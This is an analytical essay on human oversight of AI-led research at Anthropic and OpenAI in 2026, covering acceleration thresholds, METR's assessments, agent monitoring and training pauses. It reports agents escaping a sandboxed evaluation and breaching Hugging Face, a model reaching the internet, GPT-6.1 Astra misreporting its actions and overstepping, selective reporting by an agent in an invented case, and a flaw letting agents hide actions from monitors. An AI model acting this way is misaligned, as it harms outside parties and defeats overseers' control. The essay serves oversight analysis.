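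Some AI research consists of theorems, such as those about how many steps an algorithm needs, and Lean can check their proofs. Most of it consists of claims about how a trained network behaves on inputs nobody has written yet, such as "this recipe makes the model more honest". Nobody has defined honesty precisely enough for Lean, and even with a definition, researchers would mostly have to run the network and see what it does.

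A benchmark partly serves the same purpose as a formal proof. A computer determines the score, but a person has to judge whether the benchmark measures honesty, much as a mathematician judges whether the formal statement is the right one. A benchmark tests only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, whereas a proof holds for every case its statement covers. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

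### Paper, code, logs or repetition

How deep a review must go depends on which faults would matter.

| What the reviewer examines | Faults that can come to light | Faults that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence, old methods presented as new | Anything the agent did not report |
| The code | Training on test data, a different dataset from the one described | Experiments that the agent ran and dropped |
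| The logs | Selective reporting, repeated attempts at a lucky score | Steps that the system did not record |
| A repetition of the experiment | Lucky results, and undisclosed steps if someone writes new code | A measure that gives the same wrong answer every time |

Rerunning an agent's code can confirm a worthless result. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied supplied a single script to reproduce all its results. Running it would have confirmed the numbers without showing whether the conclusions followed. Also, if an agent reported a perfect score after switching datasets without disclosing it, rerunning its code would repeat the switch. A reviewer who wrote new code from the paper's description would discover the switch, because the new code would not produce a perfect score.

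Expert time is a bigger obstacle than machine time. Retraining with all 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study would take about 800 hours on one processor, or a day on 34. If an expert needed one day to judge each method, judging them all would take about seven working years. A company can reduce this by reviewing only the methods it intends to use, perhaps one for each of the ten failures. But the reviewer then also needs the logs of the rejected methods, because the best score from 150 attempts is weaker evidence than the same score from a single attempt.

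Suppose the agent in the invented case submits its training recipe as a research result. The reviewer can find the reward for shorter reasoning by reading the code, but needs the logs to learn that the agent tried 40 recipes and reported only the best. Repeating the trial with new programming problems shows how much of the gain in programming scores was luck. These three checks seem a reasonable minimum for a recipe that will shape the company's next model. The reviewer must still know why the length of the reasoning matters to the safety staff, since an agent working only to raise programming scores has no reason to explain this in the paper, the code or the logs.

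## Anthropic in 2026: work led by Claude and the threshold for acceleration

An expert can take days to judge one agent's research result properly, and a frontier company now has agents working on thousands of tasks at once. In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI R&D its model Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At the bottom level, AL0, AI takes no part in the work. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, an AI system finds the problem, decides what to do about it, tests a solution and deploys it, all without human involvement.

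In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so people and Claude collaborated on at least 64 per cent. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

### What "leads" leaves out

If the researcher at the invented company tells an agent to find a training recipe that makes the model better at programming, and the agent does the rest, the work is at AL4. It would be at AL3 if the researcher had closely directed the agent as it worked. The level doesn't depend on whether the researcher then studies the recipe carefully or approves it after a glance.

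Supervising presumably includes accepting or rejecting the result, so there should be an approval for every piece of work that Claude led. The definition doesn't cover what the approver understood or whether they could have refused. The index can therefore rise either because Claude needs less direction or because people have stopped giving it. Figures on how often supervisors sent work back, and why, would help distinguish these causes.

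Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges a risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Still, misjudgment by the rater probably doesn't explain the rise. Less than 1 per cent of all work was rated AL4 in February, so if the same rater applied the same standard in both months, it can't have been regularly mistaking collaborative work for work led by Claude. Changes in the records are a more serious worry. If employees began to write "Claude did this" where they used to describe their own edits, the index would go up even if the work stayed the same.

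Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. If that is right, the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and about one in every one to two million reaches a person through this route.

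The 50 cases are supposed to be the most worrying ones, and they are far from all of the human review, since supervisors also read some of their own agents' transcripts. But apart from code review, the person who assigned a task is probably the only one who looks at most of the results, so a lot depends on how that person supervises.

### A line at twice the old pace

The index doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. The company attached obligations to a different measure, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it owes as its models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the threshold for AI R&D in the version that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

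1. Anthropic observes, or expects, overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating AI R&D, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. These plans closely match two of the four safeguards from the 2025 expert workshop, security and the detection of misuse by agents, but not the workshop's first recommendation, that people fully understand the safety-critical details. Better security and monitoring are worth having, but a company can have both while its researchers approve recipes they haven't read.

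Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the line. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, is the company's responsible scaling officer.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework include thresholds of the same kind. The table paraphrases both documents as they stood in 2025.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | |
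| OpenAI (April 2025) | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or one model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

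A company whose rate of progress had doubled because of AI would be over Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's higher one, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Whether it had crossed Google DeepMind's would depend on how "substantially" is interpreted. The consequences also differ. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a company at the higher threshold must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is at least a form of refusal. All of the thresholds concern how much AI can do or how fast progress is, so a company could stay below every one of them even if nobody there understood its next model.

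### From a survey to a stock-market filing

METR has checked Anthropic's statements on this subject more closely than any other outside organisation. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated R&D. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

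METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it, which relied heavily on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

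METR also objected that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research well before then. This objection turned out to matter more. A footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points to another weakness, the timing. The February report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and by the time METR had finished reviewing it, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered.

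Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did address acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

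"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97 but misleading, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2 per cent, and a reader of the public version would have assumed the figure was well below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does.

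Anthropic later gave lower numbers in its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models to describe their abilities and risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times from the later card for Haiku 5.5. The second estimate left out the newest models, which Anthropic was using but had not released.

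In the first days of November, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned public share offering to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the warning concerned future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, and was still evaluating the data. It admitted that it had not always noticed significant acceleration immediately in the past and might miss it again.

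Investors can sue a company that leaves a risk out of such a filing, so lawyers include many that may never materialise, which weakens the warning as evidence. But a routine warning would have been about AI risk in general. This one refers to a specific threshold in the company's own policy, and it came three months after the public had read "not yet".

In the same financial filing, Anthropic says it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create its next frontier models fully autonomously, without "meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process", in UA.News' wording. It is also considering a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy to preserve human control over development. The word "meaningful" has no definition here, as in the Beijing statement.

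### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, a few days after the amended filing. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors had scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, records of headcount and code, and internal surveys, and they held about fifteen interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. METR depended on Anthropic for some of the work as well as for access, because two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and did some of the analysis.

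METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They disagreed among themselves and would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

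The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative choices, and a figure of only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, some of the measured acceleration is not real, because early scores that are too low exaggerate later improvement.

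METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress within twelve months, but it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in.

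Anthropic staff also told the assessors that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions are still minor but show signs of growing soon. This fits the index, on which most work is collaborative. The Indian Express reports that human researchers "remain in control of the process", but that doesn't follow from AI being used mainly as an assistant. A researcher who asks an assistant for code, runs it and accepts the assistant's account of the result has used AI only as an assistant, but may understand very little of what happened.

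In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and because individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

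METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it was able to share its general conclusions freely. Its reasons for the 80 per cent figure are mostly missing, and METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

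His reason is serious, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. This lends some support to its judgment, because the assessors were not looking for the answer they found.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence. She concludes from the public version and the wording of the policy that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. Her reasoning is that progress is about twice as fast and AI is probably the main cause, which is all the policy requires.

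The policy's wording sets a higher threshold than this suggests, because it compares present progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compares it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose the scores rose by an average of 10 points a year in that period, but by 12 points a year during the fastest sustained stretch. A present rate of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest sustained rate.

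The second condition is ambiguous as well. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72 times the old rate.

On a strict reading, AI alone must double the pace. This falls short, and the total would have to reach 2.25 for AI's share to amount to a doubling. On Cotra's reading, the total must double and AI must plausibly be the reason, for which 80 per cent seems enough. Anthropic also counts acceleration that it *expects*, so telling investors that it may cross the threshold "imminently" comes close to meeting the condition.

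Even with the wording settled, Anthropic cannot show from the measurement whether it has crossed the threshold. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure for AECI is two or more, and that leaves out the uncertainty about method. The answer then depends on who carries the burden of proof. The Beijing signatories placed it on developers, so under their rule Anthropic would have to act as though it had crossed the threshold.

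Cotra's larger argument concerns what a doubling implies about the people doing the research. Progress in AI comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. Let *s* be the share that normally comes from algorithms. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor *k*, where

(1 − *s*) + *sk* = 2, so *k* = 1 + 1/*s*.

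*k* is 2.5 if *s* is two thirds, and 3 if *s* is one half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by *k*², or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her very uncertain guess is that labour must increase 10 times.

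This is close to the 12 that employees reported, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR gives the polls almost no weight and different assumptions about *s* or about experiments would change the answer a lot. Cotra also extrapolates further, to the acceleration compounding and leading to superintelligence within a year, but she describes this extrapolation as naive.

The guess of 10 is still useful for thinking about approval. Cotra compares Anthropic's researchers to people in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. People in such a bubble would also read and think ten times as fast, so they could review everything they produced. Real researchers have faster agents but read no faster than before. If the guess is close to right, they have about ten days' worth of results to accept or refuse each working day.

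### The sceptics, and two kinds of recursion

The sceptics of METR's study include David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who work for Anthropic's competitors but were speaking for themselves. Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI and writes in his own name, describes the sceptics' doubts in the Hyperdimensional essay that calls for human control "in actual fact". They object that the study lacks empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that spending on compute has grown even faster than capabilities and seems to be driving their growth.

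METR's finding on training compute answers only part of the second objection. Ball points out that every frontier company has enormously increased its inference compute, the computing power used to run models after training, and that agents use this compute to write code, design experiments and generate data. Anthropic's policy separates acceleration by AI from acceleration by compute, but the two are hard to tell apart when a company buys more processors and runs 30,000 agents on them.

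Others doubt the benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong are tidier than real research, so scores on them exaggerate what AI can do at work. He relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google. For example, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures. METR lists the focus on verifiable tasks among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, but it also notes that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

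Ball accepts that AI is speeding up AI research, but distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In *weak recursion*, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, ironworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the material for further railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which Ball believes has never happened. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers very often specify such tasks, following objectives set by managers. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion. He thinks weak recursion could still make AI much more dangerous within about a year, and that it justifies audits and outside evaluators but not a ban on using AI to improve AI.

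The distinction clears up a confusion, since much of the alarm about METR's study concerned strong recursion and the study found mostly weak recursion. But the distinction is less clear in intermediate cases. For example, a researcher might give an agent the task "find a training recipe that improves programming". The agent plans the experiments, runs them and writes a summary, which the researcher approves without reading. Strictly by Ball's definition, the recursion is weak, because a person chose the goal and accepted the result. Anthropic would rate it AL4. If the researcher next asks the agent which task to work on and accepts its suggestion, a person still nominally specifies every task, so weak recursion can become strong without anyone removing a human step.

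Ball wants people to really be in control, so such a researcher would presumably not satisfy him. But to apply his distinction, he needs a test for whether a person's specification and approval are real, which brings back the question he set out to simplify.

### What a self-judged threshold can do

A threshold has some value even when the developer itself judges whether it has been passed. Because Anthropic committed to a number, two, METR had something definite to check, and Cotra could accuse the company of having passed it. If Anthropic's policy had been merely to act when progress became "very fast", the public and private versions of the August report would have differed only in tone. The number is probably also why the filing contains such a specific warning.

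But McCandlish has an interest in whether the threshold is judged to have been crossed. Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions requires overseers to want to reduce risk, and he may well want to. He is also a co-founder of a company whose share offering could be the largest ever. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing of late October as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. On that reading, investors are paying for the acceleration that the policy treats as a warning sign. Crossing the threshold also brings security and monitoring costs, which Anthropic postpones for as long as McCandlish judges that it hasn't been crossed.

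METR's data show the faster pace from about October 2025. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the factor was below two, and in November it said the factor might soon reach the threshold. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because nobody can estimate a new growth rate until several models have come out. That is a reason to set the threshold lower or require the safeguards sooner, so that a year of uncertainty does no harm.

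McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where Anthropic stands against its policy and what new safety steps it is taking. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold, the stricter security and monitoring requirements apply, but a researcher could still approve the next training recipe with no more care than before. The policy change Anthropic is considering would be the natural place to set a higher standard for that approval.

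### Outsiders on the inside

In his September essay calling on the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading companies take in embedded evaluators as a partial remedy for self-judgment. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. He named METR as a suitable organisation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. Mowshowitz interprets the original filing to mean that Anthropic will keep its promise to take in evaluators whatever other companies do, but will take the other steps to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

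METR's eleven-week study was a separate project that began earlier, as McCandlish pointed out, but it suggests what such evaluators could achieve. They could find that a public statement understates what the company believes privately, as METR did with the August report, and could do so within days instead of months. They could also sit with the people who supervise Claude's work and see how long they spend on a result, how often they send it back and what happens to it afterwards, which neither the index nor the threshold covers.

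Embedded evaluators' independence would depend on the terms of their access. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish evidence, and its goodwill to remain on site, has reasons to soften its criticism. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report, and METR could respond only by disclosing its level of access, that redactions had been made, and whether its findings depended on them. An embedded evaluator would need stronger protections, especially a guaranteed right to publish its overall conclusions. Mowshowitz also endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This could give lawmakers the full report without giving competitors information they could use, if the lawmakers kept it confidential.

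Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the evaluators' planned tasks at Anthropic as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key metrics. These tasks do not include refusing approval. If an embedded evaluator discovered that nobody at the company understood the recipe for the next model, they could report it, but the training run could still go ahead.

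## OpenAI in 2026: approving, pausing and refusing training runs and releases

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than people's working time.

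Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In some of those cases, a researcher may only have supplied a missing file without reviewing the agent's work. In the other successful tasks of that length, nobody intervened, and the first chance to reject anything came with the finished result.

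### Do research priorities count as approval?

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. As some evidence for this, it reports that high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of the tokens its agents write. But a decision takes very few tokens. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code and then a 25-token sentence recommending the next experiment, planning accounts for 0.05 per cent of its output, even though that sentence may determine what a team does for the next month.

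Even if people set every priority themselves, they still have to approve the work that follows. The researcher at the invented company set the priority of making the model better at programming, and the agent's recipe fully serves that priority, including the reward for shorter reasoning. But nobody has yet decided whether the recipe may go ahead. With an average share of OpenAI's agents, such a researcher would have about 25 hours of agent work to judge every day. Two hours of reviewing would allow about five minutes for each hour of agent work.

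A priority gives the researcher more control if it comes with limits, such as a rule that agents may not change the rewards for reasoning. The researcher has then approved a bounded process in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept this as control if the researcher understood what the agents could do within the limits. The agents must also stay within them.

### An approved evaluation that went outside its limits

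In July 2026, OpenAI's limits failed during an evaluation that its staff had authorised to test how well agents find and exploit software flaws in an isolated environment. Between 11 and 13 July, agents escaped that environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR also investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

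One approval covered everything those agents did over several days, and it depended on an assumption about the sandbox. Nobody at OpenAI knew when the assumption failed, so nobody withdrew the approval. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly explains why. The company had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its frontier training runs, which it had judged in advance to be the riskiest activities, and it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

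OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with an expanded monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An alert that early would have given a person time to end the evaluation. The replay was an easier test than live monitoring, though, because OpenAI's engineers already knew what had happened in July.

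Advance approval therefore needs a way to lapse when the process goes beyond what the approver had in mind. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies the Beijing signatories' burden of proof on a small scale, because the work stops if there is doubt.

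### Four decisions to stop

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. Over the next ten weeks, it made four larger decisions to stop something. Three affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Decision | OpenAI's stated grounds | What a restart required | Missing from the public accounts |
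|---|---|---|---|
| A two-week pause in RL training of the newest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring, with a separate check of each type of work | Who approved each restart |
| Holding back the largest planned RL run until 28 August | The incident, and signs that a new model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities | Smaller runs, checks of the safeguards, more evidence of alignment | How much evidence was enough |
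| A pause in training the most capable models in September | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error | No internet access, and defences that OpenAI had tested with its own agents | Who approved the restart on 1 October |
| Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | More deception and more overstepping than in GPT-6 Astra | Nothing, since OpenAI dropped this version | What test results would have been acceptable |

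OpenAI attributes all four decisions to the company, and in its August and September posts it doesn't name anyone who ordered a pause or approved a restart. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Mowshowitz quotes her account in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain may have made the decision or only reported it. The public therefore can't tell who gives the largest approvals in AI development.

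The evidence for restarting the largest run is also unclear. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the run was waiting for more evidence of alignment (that the models behave as their developers intend). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explained the restart by saying that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say what evidence of alignment had persuaded it.

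The same post also reports encouraging test results. OpenAI's researchers modelled tests on the July incident, giving models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Without its production safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. On this and other evidence, OpenAI approved Astra for release with restrictions on its most advanced cyber capabilities, although it was the first model the company had classed as "Critical" in that field.

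But the large run was meant to train future versions of Astra, and good results for one version are weak evidence about the next. Less than a month later, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within the scope of its task than its predecessor, which the company had praised for this. OpenAI evaluated the new version separately and refused to approve it, whereas an approval for "Astra and its updates" would already have covered it.

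The September pause began after a model in training reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. This was a more realistic test than the July replay because nobody had planned it. OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that models now practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI will keep them offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not disclosed what those safeguards would be.

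### What the refusals stopped

Refusal was evidently a real option for OpenAI as a company. OpenAI says its new security standards came at "great cost" and delayed frontier research. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the July attack alone had probably cost between 4 and 15 million dollars. However, all four refusals followed an incident or worrying test results, and none of them stopped a run because the staff did not understand it.

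The pauses were also only partial. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and slowed the model's development. It told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra models now had to run in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while that for RL on other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI calculates that the increase made up for about 85 per cent of the fall.

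Going by these figures, Astra had been using about a quarter of this computing power, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The shift to other models is harmless or even desirable if the danger lies in Astra itself. It is less reassuring if the danger is self-improvement, because researchers can develop a training method on a weaker model this week and apply it to the stronger one next month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing parts of their work but neither was stopping.

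A cancelled release has a similar limit, since the company can still use the model internally. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use, which is the right point for a check if the concern is self-improvement. OpenAI also hopes to train later models from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, so its refusal to release the finished version did not rule out further development from that base.

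### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

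Training poses its own problem for safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An aircraft's design stays the same during a flight, but a model may gain new abilities during a training run, so a safety case for the whole run would have to cover a system that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's wording, "before continuing", allows for a better arrangement in which people approve the run one stage at a time.

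OpenAI's case would depend on claims about alignment training, containment and monitoring. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) summarises how they fit together. Alignment training should keep the model from trying anything harmful. If it tries anyway, containment should make escape hard, and if the model escapes, monitoring should catch it before it does harm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI would do to support each claim.

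For alignment training, developers would fix training tasks that reward cheating and penalise the model when it exploits its environment. Good test results could still be misleading if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, so OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and set levels at which the run must stop. It also wants to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work, so that training doesn't teach the model to conceal its thoughts. This wouldn't stop the invented recipe, because a grader can reward brevity by counting words without reading them, and the safety staff would still have less reasoning to read.

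For containment, developers would use snapshots of the model in training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, then fix the weaknesses they find. For monitoring, they would run a live system that misses very little and keep records that nobody can alter. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

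The three claims support each other only if they don't fail together. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one run out of ten, one attempt in ten gets past containment, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in one run out of a thousand. But if the method a model uses to escape containment also hides it from the monitors, monitoring misses every escape, and harm occurs in one run out of a hundred. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that developers assess each part of a system separately, then look for dangerous interactions between the parts. There was good reason to look for them at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, found a flaw there that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

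### What an approver would need to see for one claim

An approver who reads only that monitoring performed well in tests can't sensibly accept or reject a claim such as "if the model reaches the internet during this run, we will stop it before it harms anyone outside the company".

The approver would first need proof that the monitors process every action the model takes. The sandbox could keep its own count of these actions, and the approver could compare it with the number the monitors processed. If the sandbox recorded two million actions and the monitors processed 1.9 million, the case would fail, however good the monitors were.

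Testers can also estimate the share of escapes that the monitors catch by staging attempts that the monitors' builders have never seen, but they need many. If the monitors catch all of 100 staged attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 attempts without a miss. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of escape the testers thought of.

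The response must also be fast enough to prevent the harm. In September, a person began to review the alert about 18 minutes after the breach, and the teams may take up to 30 minutes to decide. Since November, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The total is about 49 minutes, which would have been enough in July, when more than 30 hours remained, but is far too slow for a model that needs two minutes to send out a stolen file. OpenAI now also stops the work automatically when its monitors detect internet contact. This removes the human delay but not the detection delay, which was up to 15 minutes in September. The safety case would have to state which harms it covers and how long each would take.

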